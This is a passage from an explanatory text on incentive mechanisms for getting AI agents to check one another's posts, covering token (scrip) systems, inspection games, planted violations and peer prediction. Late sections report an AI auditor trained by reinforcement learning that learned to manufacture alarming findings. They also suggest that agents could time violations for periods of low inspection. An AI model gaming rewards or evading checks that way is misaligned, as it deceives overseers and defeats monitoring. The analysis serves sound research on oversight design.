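Contributions declined over the ten rounds in almost every city when there was no punishment, but held steady or rose when there was. The levels with punishment differed widely between cities. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens for six of the cities.

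| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the effect was only weakly significant in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. Participants punished free-riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere. The cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which means punishing members who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities participants punished generous members as harshly as free-riders. Participants contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

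Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. A member punished for giving too little did not know who was responsible, but could guess that it was a high contributor. Across all cities combined, participants who received more punishment in one round engaged in more antisocial punishment in the next, although the effect was clear in only about half of the individual cities. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues see this as another reason why modern societies leave punishment to the state.

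Even when punishment is well aimed, each punishment point destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Each additional token contributed to the project gives the group a net gain of only 0.6 tokens, so a point must raise contributions by nearly seven tokens for the group to break even.

A designer who relies on agents to punish one another must therefore expect offenders to use the same power against those who check them. The experiments also leave out the effort of finding a violation, which is the main burden in the posting example. Participants were shown every contribution and paid only to punish. Their behaviour is good evidence that people will spend money to punish an offender they have already identified, but weaker evidence that they would spend an hour tracing a photograph in case someone had copied it. A program that a company has built to sell shoes may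 not be inclined to punish even a known offender, though some AI agents do report violations without being paid.

### Fines and new names

If goodwill and anger are not enough to motivate checking, somebody has to pay the checkers. Fines are an attractive source of money because they make violators pay for the search. Alechina and colleagues reject fines for open systems, where an agent that owes one can leave and return under a different identity.

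An agent will pay a fine only if it would lose more by abandoning its name. The name may be valuable because it carries a good reputation or a list of customers, or because registering a new one is expensive. The system can't collect more than the name is worth, so fines can fund the checking only if an offender's name is worth at least α/b, the average effort of finding one violation. This threshold rises as compliance improves, which makes fines harder to rely on. With α at 0.1, it is half the benefit of a post when one post in five is bad, and fifty times the benefit when one in 500 is.

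Agents that plan to break a norm can also choose which account to lose. An owner with ninety agents on Moltbook could keep one respectable account for ordinary business and use the others for prohibited posts. The average value of an account would then be a poor measure of how much the system could collect from offenders.

Agents can also weaken ostracism by taking new names. The limit of one violation per neighbour applies to each identity, so an offender that returns four times under a new name and finds ten neighbours each time can commit fifty violations instead of ten. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that agents treat a new link as high-risk, and give it no access to anyone else's neighbours, until the agent behind it has proved trustworthy.

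This penalises honest newcomers for the behaviour of returning offenders. A compulsory deposit, from which the system could deduct fines, would have the same effect. When one post in 500 is bad, a newcomer would have to deposit the value of fifty posts before making its first, to cover the search for bad posts. Alechina and colleagues avoid the problem by funding the checkers from a posting fee, which an agent has to pay whatever name it uses.

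## How can agents be paid for checking without money or fines?

Alechina and colleagues reward checkers with tokens that agents can spend only on posting. They took the idea from research on how to get users of file-sharing networks to send files as well as download them.

### Tokens in file-sharing networks

On a file-sharing network, sending a file uses the sender's bandwidth and brings the sender nothing, so many users only download. Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, cite measurements of Gnutella, an early network of this kind. Almost 70% of its users shared no files, and 1% of the computers that did share provided nearly half of the responses.

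Friedman and colleagues proposed that users give one token for each download to the user who sends the file. In each round of their model, a randomly chosen agent wants a file. The agents that have it decide whether to volunteer, and one randomly chosen volunteer sends it. The agent that receives the file gains 1 and hands over a token, while the sender loses α. An agent that never sends files runs out of tokens and can no longer download.

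Tokens are useful only for downloading, so an agent wants some in reserve but has no reason to collect them endlessly. A second token is useful to an agent with one, because it may want two files before it gets another chance to earn. An agent with fifty would not spend a new token until the other fifty were gone, and a download that far off, once discounted, is worth less than the effort of earning the token now. Friedman and colleagues therefore consider threshold strategies, in which an agent volunteers only while it holds fewer than k tokens.

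Checking posts is harder to reward than sharing files, because anyone can see whether a file has arrived, but nobody can see whether a checker has really examined a post that contains no violation. Alechina and colleagues therefore reward a checker only when it finds a violation.

### One round of the mechanism

The mechanism for inadvertent violations, where each post is bad with probability b, works as follows.

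1. The system draws a random agent to post. If that agent has no tokens, it cannot post and the round ends.
2. The poster gives one token to a random agent that is below the maximum holding.
3. The poster asks for volunteers. Every other agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers, and the system draws one of them.
4. The volunteer checks the post. If it is clean, it goes up and the checker gets no tokens.
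5. If the post is bad, the system discards it. A random agent with at least 1/b tokens then gives 1/b tokens to the checker.

Suppose six agents share 12 tokens, with k = 5 and b = 0.2, so a find earns five tokens. The table shows their holdings over four rounds.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
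| After round 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| After round 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In round 1, A posts and its token goes to D. Everyone except C volunteers, because C already has six tokens. The system draws E, who finds nothing wrong, so the post goes up and E gets nothing for checking. In round 2, the system draws B, who has no tokens and misses its chance to post.

In round 3, D posts and gives its token to B. The system draws F as checker, and F finds a copied photograph. D loses both its token and the benefit of the post. C is the only agent with at least five tokens, so C pays F. In round 4, F posts and gives a token to A, and C checks the post and finds it clean. F now has four tokens and will volunteer again.

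If C had found a violation in round 4, nobody could have paid the reward, because no agent had five tokens. This is a danger only in very small groups. In a system of 1,000 agents with the same average holding, about 138 could typically pay.

### Why a find earns 1/b tokens

Finding a violation takes five checks on average when b = 0.2, so a reward of five tokens works out to one token per check, the number needed to make a post. If one post in fifty were bad, the reward would have to be fifty tokens.

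Agents earn tokens only for violations they find and report, so an agent gains nothing by volunteering to check and then only pretending to. An agent that finds a violation and doesn't report it misses out on five tokens, and false accusations earn nothing. Alechina and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody needs to check the checkers, at least as long as each agent acts alone.

The disadvantage is that a checker's income depends on luck. With b = 0.2, about a third of agents find nothing in their first five checks, and about a tenth find nothing in their first ten. If one post in fifty is bad, a checker has a 36% chance of earning no tokens in fifty checks.

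### Why the agents hold the tokens

In a simpler design, a central bank would collect one token for each post and give tokens to the finders. The bank would break even on average, but after N posts the typical gap between tokens collected and tokens given out is 2√N when b = 0.2. For 100 agents with 200 tokens between them, that gap would equal the whole supply after 10,000 posts. Few agents would have enough tokens to post after the checkers had a run of bad luck, while a run of good luck would leave most agents with plenty of tokens and no reason to check.

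Alechina and colleagues avoid this by having agents pass tokens directly to one another, without a separate bank, so the total number of tokens never changes.

C pays for a violation by D, but this is roughly fair when violations are inadvertent and equally common among all agents, because each agent then pays about as much in the long run as it would if violators paid for themselves. Charging the poster would also make posting harder, because every agent would need six tokens before it could post, one for the fee and five in case the post turned out to be bad.

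### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 states that for every ε greater than 0, if there are enough agents and their discount factors are all close enough to 1, there is a threshold k such that everyone using k is an ε-equilibrium. When k is positive, at least one agent checks each post. Checks never miss a violation, so no bad post appears, which Alechina and colleagues call perfect enforcement.

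The proof follows Kash, Friedman and Halpern's *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012). The first step is to assume that all agents use the same threshold and work out how the tokens will be distributed among them. Together, the agents' holdings form a Markov chain, meaning that they change at random from round to round with probabilities that depend only on the current holdings.

This chain is reversible, which here means that each change is exactly as likely as its opposite. Suppose A posts and its token goes to B. The system draws A with probability 1/n and sends the token to B with probability 1/m, where m is the number of other agents below the maximum holding. Once B has the token, the system is just as likely to draw B and send the token to A. The same is true of rewards, because an agent that has just given five tokens has few enough left to volunteer, and the agent that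 received them has enough to give a reward. Strictly, this requires a maximum holding of k + 1/b − 1, which the simulations use, instead of the k + 1/b that Alechina and colleagues state, because an agent with ten tokens would still have five after giving a reward and would not volunteer.

In the long run, every possible list of holdings is therefore equally likely. But some distributions fit many more lists than others. If 100 agents share two tokens, there are 100 ways for one agent to have both and 4,950 ways for two agents to have one each, so two different agents hold the tokens about 98% of the time. In a large system, almost all lists have nearly the same distribution, the one with the highest entropy, which measures how many lists fit a distribution.

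Kash and colleagues give a formula for this distribution. When all agents are alike, the share of agents with i tokens is proportional to λ^i, where λ is the number that gives the correct average holding. With an average of two tokens and a maximum of nine, λ is about 0.694, which gives the following distribution.

| Tokens held | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents | 31% | 22% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 14% |

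If the threshold is five, about 86% of agents volunteer in any round. This share hardly changes, so each agent can predict how much competition it will face and how long it will take to earn tokens. A check always lowers the agent's utility by α, but the more tokens the agent already has, the less it values any the check may bring, because it will take longer to spend them. The agent's best reply is therefore also a threshold strategy, though perhaps with a different threshold from everyone else's.

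The last step is to show that some threshold is the best reply to itself. If the others raise their thresholds, more of them volunteer, tokens become harder to earn, and it makes sense to keep a larger reserve. The best reply therefore never falls when the others' threshold rises. A theorem by Alfred Tarski guarantees that such a function has a fixed point, a threshold k to which the best reply is k. Kash and colleagues show that it can be found by starting with everyone always volunteering, working out the best reply, then the best reply to that, and so on until the threshold stops changing.

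The statement of Theorem 1 omits the condition that α, the effort of a check, must be less than 1 − b, where b is the probability that the system discards a post. A check earns one token on average, and a token on the posting site is worth at most 1 − b because the system may discard the post it buys. With b = 0.2, agents will check only if α is less than 0.8. In a file-sharing network, a token always buys a download worth 1, so any effort below 1 can be worthwhile.

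### More than one equilibrium

Tokens do not remove the equilibrium in which nobody checks (a threshold of zero). This assumes that agents can post without tokens when there are no checkers. If posting still required a token, an agent that had run out would have good reason to start checking.

There may also be several equilibria in which agents work. Kash and colleagues give an example with equilibria at thresholds of zero, five and ten. Five is the best of the three for the agents as a group, because fewer agents run out when agents save less, but it is unstable. If most agents use a threshold slightly above five, the best reply is higher still, and repeated adjustment leads to ten, whereas starting slightly below five leads to zero.

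A designer can influence which equilibrium the agents choose. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the system publish the threshold and ask everyone to use it. If enough agents do, the others should have no reason to depart from it. They add that the system could threaten to shut down if nobody checks.

### Too few tokens and too many

How well the mechanism works depends heavily on the average number of tokens per agent. With an average of two and a threshold of five, 31% of agents have no tokens at any given time, so almost a third of the chances to post go unused. The earlier comparison, with α = 0.1 and harm of 2 per bad post, assumed that every agent had a token to post with, and gave welfare of 0.7 per round with checks and 0.6 without. When 31% of agents cannot post, welfare with checks falls to 0.48, and the site would be better off without them. Alechina and colleagues say that their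 comparison still holds if agents are occasionally short of a token, but a 31% shortage is too frequent for that claim to cover.

Increasing the average to four tokens per agent leaves about 13% of agents with none and raises welfare with checks to 0.61, provided that agents keep the same threshold. But agents with more tokens are less inclined to work to earn another.

*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) illustrates both dangers with the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington who paid one another in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point many couples wanted to save coupons, so they stayed home and looked for babysitting work. Since a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, nobody could save. The co-op tried requiring members to go out, which failed, and then issued more coupons, which worked very well.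 Eventually it issued so many that most couples felt rich, and those who wanted an evening out could not find a babysitter.

Kash and colleagues prove that the collapse in their model is sudden and happens at a critical average number of tokens per agent. Below this average, there is an equilibrium in which agents work, and adding tokens improves welfare because fewer agents run out. But adding tokens also lowers the agents' best replies. Above the critical average, the best reply to every positive threshold is lower than that threshold, so no positive threshold is an equilibrium. Welfare is therefore highest just before the collapse. They advise designers to stay somewhat below the critical average, because a small error in estimating what the agents want could stop all work.

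Alechina and colleagues apply the same reasoning to posting. They calculate that a volunteer is certain to be available if agents hold an average of fewer than k − (k − 1)/n tokens, which is 4.996 for 1,000 agents with a threshold of five. But a designer cannot just set the average at 4.9, because at that average agents may no longer want to use a threshold of five.

Agents that work for nothing can also make a file-sharing network collapse. In an example from Kash and colleagues, each agent can supply 1% of the files that others want, and sending a file lowers the sender's utility by 0.1. About 1,145 agents that send files for free are enough to make everyone else stop sending them, however large the network is. Unpaid checkers would be less disruptive on the posting site, because an agent still needs a token to post. But they would make tokens harder to earn by taking some of the checks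 from agents that need the reward.

### Why newcomers start with nothing

Alechina and colleagues give newcomers no tokens. If the site gave each newcomer five, an agent could make five posts without checking anything, leave, and return under a new name for another five. A newcomer can earn tokens by checking, or receive one from a poster.

With an average of two tokens and a threshold of five, a newcomer that always volunteers waits an average of about 1.2 units of time for its first token, slightly longer than an agent typically waits for a chance to post. This is a much lighter burden than a deposit worth fifty posts. But about four out of five newcomers would receive their first token from a poster before finding any violation. Starting with no tokens removes the advantage of rejoining, but an owner with many accounts can still collect posters' tokens in all of them.

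Newcomers also lower the average number of tokens per agent. If 250 agents join a system of 1,000 agents with 2,000 tokens, the average falls from 2 to 1.6. Alechina and colleagues would restore the average by multiplying every agent's tokens by the same factor, in this case 1.25, which still leaves the newcomers with none. Friedman and colleagues prefer to adjust the price, which has the same effect. If a post costs 0.8 tokens instead of 1, an agent with the average 1.6 tokens can still buy two posts.

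### What the simulations found

Theorem 1 applies when n is large enough, but it gives no minimum value. To find how large n must be, Alechina and colleagues simulated systems with an average of two tokens per agent, a threshold of five and b = 0.2. They reported the Euclidean distance between the simulated and predicted shares of agents holding each number of tokens, which is 0 when the shares are identical.

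Over a million rounds, systems of 1,000 agents stayed within 0.005 of the prediction and systems of 100 agents within 0.05. These figures are probably squared distances, because they fall tenfold when the number of agents rises tenfold, whereas an ordinary distance caused by random fluctuation would fall only about threefold. If so, the largest deviation was equivalent to about 5% of agents holding a different number of tokens than predicted in the larger systems, and about 16% in the smaller ones. Neither deviation would leave the system short of volunteers, since 86% of agents are normally willing to check.

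The systems also settled quickly. Alechina and colleagues started some with the most unequal distribution possible, in which every agent had either no tokens or nine. Even these came close to the predicted distribution after about five rounds per agent.

Alechina and colleagues also tested a gentler way of rewarding finders, in which five agents give one token each instead of one agent giving five. They expected this to make no difference, but the long-run distribution moved by 0.152. By calculation, about 42% of agents have no tokens under this rule, compared with 31% under the original one. They still favour the change overall, because no agent suddenly loses five tokens and the system settles slightly faster. They suggest adding tokens to reduce the number of agents without any.

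### Would agents choose to follow the strategy?

The researchers programmed every simulated agent to volunteer whenever it had fewer than five tokens. The simulations therefore show how tokens circulate among agents that follow this strategy, but not whether an agent would gain by deviating from it.

We can calculate this from the predicted distribution. Suppose α = 0.1 and everyone else uses a threshold of five. The table shows the long-run results for a single, very patient agent in a large system.

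| When the agent volunteers | Chances to post it can use | Checks per unit of time | Payoff per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 0 | 0.478 |
| Only when it has no tokens | 66% | 0.27 | 0.502 |
| Whenever it has fewer than five | 69% | 0.69 | 0.480 |

An agent that never checks does almost as well as one that follows the strategy, because posters give their tokens to random agents whether or not those agents check. An agent that checks only when it has run out of tokens does better than either. A larger reserve is hardly worth building, because an agent with five or more tokens has to give tokens to a finder about once per unit of time.

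A threshold of five is therefore not an equilibrium with these values. Alechina and colleagues did not claim that it was, and they describe their choice of values as arbitrary. But in their proof sketch they consider whether agents will avoid holding 1/b tokens so as not to have to pay, and they dismiss this, arguing that sufficiently patient agents would still volunteer. The payoffs in the table are for an agent with almost unlimited patience, so patience alone does not solve the problem. A lower threshold could still be an equilibrium.

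Taking one token from each of five agents gives agents a much stronger reason to check. Agents with only a few tokens then have to give up tokens too, so one that never checks can use only 29% of its chances to post. Its payoff is 0.23, compared with 0.40 for an agent that follows the strategy. However, more agents are unable to post unless the designer adds tokens.

Real agents might also change their strategies as they learn. Kash and colleagues' simulations assume that agents keep to their thresholds even when the distribution is far from the prediction. They acknowledge that a system might settle more slowly if agents found a better strategy in the meantime, but they consider large deviations too rare for this to matter much.

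*Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) studies agents that keep to one strategy for a while, occasionally try others, and then switch to whichever has worked best. In large systems where repeated best replies settle down, most of these agents end up close to an equilibrium, and in simulations thousands of agents did so within a few thousand rounds. This is encouraging because best replies do settle down in games where an agent's best reply rises with what others do, as it does with thresholds.

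But in that study an agent's payoff in each round depends only on what the agents do in that round. Tokens carry over between rounds, so the benefit of a check may come much later, and four out of five checks earn no tokens. An agent would need a long record to notice the difference between a payoff of 0.480 and one of 0.502.

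## What changes when agents break the norm on purpose?

Checks cannot deter mistakes, so when violations are inadvertent, checkers always have some to find. An agent that breaks norms deliberately considers the risk of being checked.

In the strategic version of the posting example, each agent decides whether its post will be good or bad. A good post is still worth 1 to the agent. A bad post is worth κ, which is more than 1, if it is published, but nothing if a checker finds the violation. For the shoe company's program, κ would be 2 if a copyrighted photograph of a famous runner sold twice as many shoes as the company's own pictures.

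### Why perfect enforcement cannot last

Alechina and colleagues prove by contradiction that this game has no equilibrium with perfect enforcement (Theorem 2).

1. If checkers catch every bad post, a bad post brings nothing and a good one brings 1, so no agent submits bad posts.
2. Checkers then never find a violation and never earn tokens. Since each check still costs α, they stop checking.
3. If nobody checks, a bad post goes up and brings κ. An agent therefore gains by submitting one, so the starting point was not an equilibrium.

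In the 2016 version of the proof by Alechina and colleagues, agents still volunteer at the second step but report that posts are clean without looking at them. The proof also requires that nobody can block a good post. Otherwise, agents might threaten to reject the good posts of anyone who never submitted a bad one, so that they would still have monitoring work.

Raising the reward for finding violations does not help, because a checker that finds none still earns nothing. Blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority, have the same problem, which researchers call the Verifier's Dilemma. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states it as a theorem. If checking takes effort, honest work always passes, and a checker can report only success or failure, then no system of rewards has an equilibrium in which everyone always works and checks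 honestly.

### The inspection game

Economists study this conflict as the inspection game, which grew out of arms control research in the 1960s. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector prefers to inspect only if the other player violates, and the other player prefers to violate only if there is no inspection. Whatever the two do, one of them would rather have done something else, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their two options.

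*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the probabilities for a simple version of the game. The inspector inspects with a probability equal to the gain from a crime divided by the penalty. The citizen commits a crime with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal. If a crime gains 1 and the penalty is 4, inspectors inspect a quarter of the time. If an inspection costs 1 and a catch earns 10, citizens commit crimes a tenth of the time. Doubling the penalty to 8 halves the inspection rate but leaves the crime rate unchanged.

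On the posting site, an agent that switches from a good post to a bad one gains κ − 1 if nobody checks. Being checked reduces that gain by κ. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two posts when the rate of checking is (κ − 1)/κ, or 1 − 1/κ, and Alechina and colleagues use this rate in their mechanism.

### Checking at random

The designer chooses a tolerable rate of bad posts, β*, instead of trying to catch every violation. The site checks each post with probability 1 − 1/κ. It decides whether to check only after the agent submits the post, because an agent that knew no check was coming would always submit a bad one. A bad post goes up with probability 1/κ and is then worth κ to the agent, so its expected value is 1, the same as for a good post.

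Suppose κ is 2 and β* is 0.01. The site then orders checks on half the posts, and a checker earns 1/β* = 100 tokens for each violation found. If 1% of submitted posts are bad, a checker finds a violation once in a hundred checks, so they again earn one token per check on average. Half the bad posts escape checking, so about 0.5% of submitted posts are bad and still go up.

An agent must have a token to submit a post, but gives it up only if the site orders a check. Without that requirement, an agent with no tokens would do best to submit bad posts. The site orders a check in half of cases, and the agent would then lose even a good post because it had no token to give up. In the other half, a bad post would bring it twice as much as a good one.

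The 100-token reward would be hard to collect, because the mechanism takes all 100 from one random agent that has at least that many. With an average of two tokens per agent, each agent is predicted to have less than one chance in a trillion of holding 100. Even with an average of 20, fewer than one agent in a hundred would have enough. The designer would probably have to collect one token from each of 100 agents, a larger version of the gentler rule that Alechina and colleagues tested with five. Each agent would also find violations rarely, about once in every 200 posts it submits, because an average agent makes one check for every two posts.

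### Adjusting the rate

When the site checks half the posts, agents do equally well whether they submit 1% bad posts or nothing but bad posts. To keep the rate near β*, the site tracks the share of posts that turn out to be bad, β, and orders checks with probability

1 − β*/(βκ).

The table shows the results for κ = 2 and β* = 0.01.

| Posts submitted that are bad | Posts checked | Expected value of a bad post | Posts that are bad and go up |
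|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Agents do better by submitting a good post when the share of bad posts, β, is above β*, and a bad post when it is below. The last column stays the same because the share of posts that are bad and escape a check is β × β*/(βκ) = β*/κ, which doesn't depend on β. The rule therefore limits the harm even if agents never settle at β*, as long as enough of them volunteer and the site measures β accurately.

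β is hard to measure accurately because the site can detect violations only in posts that somebody has checked. It must calculate β as a share of those posts. If it divided the violations found by the number of all posts, a true rate of 1% would look like 0.5%, and the rule would stop the checks.

Alechina and colleagues suggest that the site keep to the fixed rate for about 1,000 rounds, then adjust it only when β is more than two standard deviations from β*, to avoid reacting to chance. In the example, checkers find about five bad posts in the first 1,000 rounds on average, but there is a 0.7% chance that they find none, in which case the rule would end all checking. β would then stay at zero because no bad posts could be found, and checking would never resume, even if every agent began to submit bad posts. A minimum rate, such as checking one post in twenty, would prevent this.

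### Theorem 3 and its weak points

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to this mechanism. If there are enough agents and they are patient enough, some threshold k again gives an ε-equilibrium, in which agents submit bad posts with probability β*. The designer can make β* arbitrarily small but not zero.

The proof relies on good and bad posts having the same expected value. An agent's choice of post therefore doesn't affect whether it wants to earn tokens, and the argument for Theorem 1 still applies. Tokens just change hands less often because the site orders fewer checks.

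The theorem shows that no agent gains much by moving away from β*, but it gives agents no reason to choose β*, since an agent that never breaks the norm does just as well. Game theorists usually expect an indifferent agent to comply when the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance, as the site does here. Von Stengel explains that if the agent did not comply, the inspector could commit to a slightly higher rate and make compliance strictly better. An ordinary inspector would welcome full compliance, but on the posting site it would leave the checkers without an income. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge the perverse result that it is in the site's interest for agents to submit a bad post now and then.

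Checkers rewarded for finding violations would want more of them. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, studied an inspection game in which the inspector commits to a strategy, and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations. This is a good reason to set the rate of checking by a fixed rule rather than let the checkers choose it.

Agents that learn from experience may never settle into stable behaviour. Ishikawa and Fontanari modelled large populations in which citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers. When crime is rare, inspectors stop inspecting; crime then rises, and inspection becomes profitable again. The crime and inspection rates circle the equilibrium without reaching it. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), however, the inspector responds directly to the current crime rate, and the model has a stable equilibrium.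 The posting site resembles this second model because it adjusts the inspection rate itself. But it calculates β from all rounds so far, so after a long quiet period it would respond slowly to a change in behaviour.

Experiments suggest that people and language models adapt to an inspector. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 67 people play 150 rounds as an employee who could work or shirk, against a program that decided whether to inspect. A model in which players anticipate their own influence on the inspector fitted the people's choices better than one in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Agents running GPT-5 earned about as much as the people. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when prompted to predict the inspector's choice before making its own. Agents like these could not predict an individual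 random check on the posting site, but they might notice when the rate of checks was low and save their violations for those periods.

The designer also has to know κ. Suppose the true value is 3 but the site assumes 2. At a fixed rate of 50%, a bad post is then worth 1.5, so every agent submits only bad posts. The feedback rule makes this error much less serious. The share of bad posts submitted rises until their expected value falls to 1, at 1.5% instead of 1%, and the share that is published is still 0.5%.

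In practice κ will differ between agents, and those with the most to gain will submit most of the bad posts. If one agent in twenty has a κ of 10 and the rest have a κ of 2, the rule settles with those few submitting only bad posts and the site checking 90% of all posts. The other agents comply, but they must do nearly twice as much checking as the designer planned.

### When deliberate violations are worth checking for

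Alechina and colleagues assume that without checks every agent would submit bad posts. Each round would then bring the poster κ and cost the system C, for a total of κ − C. With random checks, the poster's expected gain is 1, and the average cost of checking is (1 − 1/κ)α. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

1 − (1 − 1/κ)α > κ − C, or equivalently C > κ − 1 + (1 − 1/κ)α.

With κ = 2 and α = 0.1, the harm from a bad post has to exceed 1.05. This formula leaves out the harm from bad posts that escape a check, which averages Cβ*/κ per round. Including it raises the threshold to about 1.055.

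The limit is much lower than for mistakes, where it would be 11 if 1% of posts were bad. Checks for deliberate violations prevent both the bad posts that checkers find and those that agents decide not to submit.

The number of violations that checks prevent depends on how many agents would otherwise break the norm. If only one agent in ten would ever do so, the limit is about 1.6, and if only one in a hundred would, it is 12. A site whose users are mostly honest may therefore gain little from the mechanism. Alechina and colleagues note that bad posts may also become less profitable when everybody submits them. This would strengthen the case for checking.

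### Planting violations

A designer can plant false violations so that checkers have something to find when there are no real ones. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the cash in the till with the bills each night. Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

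Airport security uses the same method when it projects images of bombs onto baggage inspectors' screens. Rahman also mentions Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Customers who want workers to judge the quality of images mix in some images whose quality they already know.

On the posting site, a trusted party could plant one bad post among every hundred that checkers examine, and withdraw any they missed. Checkers would then find violations even if every agent complied, so the site would no longer need to keep agents indifferent between complying and violating. It could check 60% of posts, for example, which would reduce the value of a bad post to 0.8 and give agents a definite reason to comply. It could even check every post and enforce the norm perfectly, because the second step of the impossibility proof no longer holds. The planted posts would add only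 about 1% to the checkers' work.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system that plants errors without a trusted party. Agents in TrueBit carry out computations for customers. The agent that does a task prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, and commits to both before it knows which it will have to publish. A random draw then selects the answer, using a secret number from the agent and data that the network produces after the agent has committed. About once in 1,000 tasks, the agent has to publish the incorrect answer. A checker who reports the error wins a jackpot, and the customer still receives the correct answer.

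The jackpots for finding planted errors have to cover the checks that find nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of each task for checking and settling disputes. Checkers may also need higher pay because their income is irregular. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the lure of the planted errors the system's "Achilles' heel" because people will look for ways to win jackpots without doing the checks.

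Checkers can exploit planted violations by finding out where they are. An agent that knows about one can tell an accomplice, who then collects the reward without checking anything. Rahman concedes that his contract has the same weakness. Checkers can also stop looking too soon. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) considers checkers who have to examine several stages of an AI model's training. If planted errors are so common that a checker will probably find one in the first stage, it may skip the rest.

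Planted violations also work best when anyone can confirm a reported violation. Zhao and colleagues note that if confirming a report takes a lot of work, the system needs further checkers or a vote to decide who deserves the reward. Alechina and colleagues' committee mechanism for such cases does not rely on deliberate violations.

### Deposits and proof of effort

Deposits reduce how much checking a site needs. If an offender also loses a deposit worth D, the checking rate that leaves it indifferent falls from (κ − 1)/κ to (κ − 1)/(κ + D). With κ = 2 and a deposit of 8, the site needs to check 10% of posts instead of 50%. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) applies a similar rule to companies that run language models for customers and might secretly substitute a cheaper model. Cheating does not pay if the chance of an audit, multiplied by the part of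 the deposit at risk, is at least the saving.

That calculation assumes an honest auditor. As in the inspection game, a larger penalty means fewer inspections are needed to deter violations, but it gives inspectors no reason to inspect. On the posting site, a larger penalty would also bring back the burden on newcomers that Alechina and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Some systems don't need deliberate violations because they pay agents for checking, once the agents have proved that they did the work. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces jackpots with such a proof. Each agent repeats the computation and submits a digital fingerprint of every step, combined with its own secret so that agents cannot copy one another. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses a similar method to check the output of language models. Each checker must commit to its results before it learns which parts the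 system will inspect, and it earns nothing if those parts are wrong.

Checkers can then earn a steady income even if nobody ever cheats. But the method requires the check to be a fixed calculation, which leaves the same intermediate results whoever performs it. An agent that searches the web for the source of a photograph, or considers whether a comment is defamatory, produces no such record.

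## Who checks the checkers when a violation cannot be proved?

A checker can prove that a photograph was copied by producing the original, but a Wikipedia editor who considers an article unbalanced has no comparable proof, and other editors may honestly disagree. If the site gave tokens for every reported violation, checkers could earn them by objecting to everything. They could also reject articles because they dislike the point of view, or approve a friend's bad article, and nobody could prove that they had voted dishonestly.

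AI auditors can learn to exploit such rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then used a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Both times the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and false alarms stayed low only when some models had nothing planted in them. Rosu and Wang knew which models those were, but a site whose norms need judgement has to reward checkers without knowing who is right.

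### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a solution called peer prediction, which pays each rater based on how their report compares with another rater's. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Each rater likes a good product with probability 0.85 and a poor one with probability 0.45, so the overall probability that a rater likes the product is 0.65.

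Simply paying raters for agreeing with one another fails because it can reward dishonest ratings. A rater who dislikes the product will suspect that it is poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will like it. The first rater is therefore more likely to agree with the next by claiming to have liked it.

Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast. If a rater reports liking the product, the site calculates a 71% chance that another rater liked it too. If the rater reports disliking it, that chance is 54%. The site then pays the first rater according to the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. One suitable payment is the natural logarithm of this probability plus a constant that prevents negative payments. With a constant of 1.24, the payments are as follows.

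| | Other rater liked it | Other rater disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports liking it | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rater reports disliking it | 0.62 | 0.48 |

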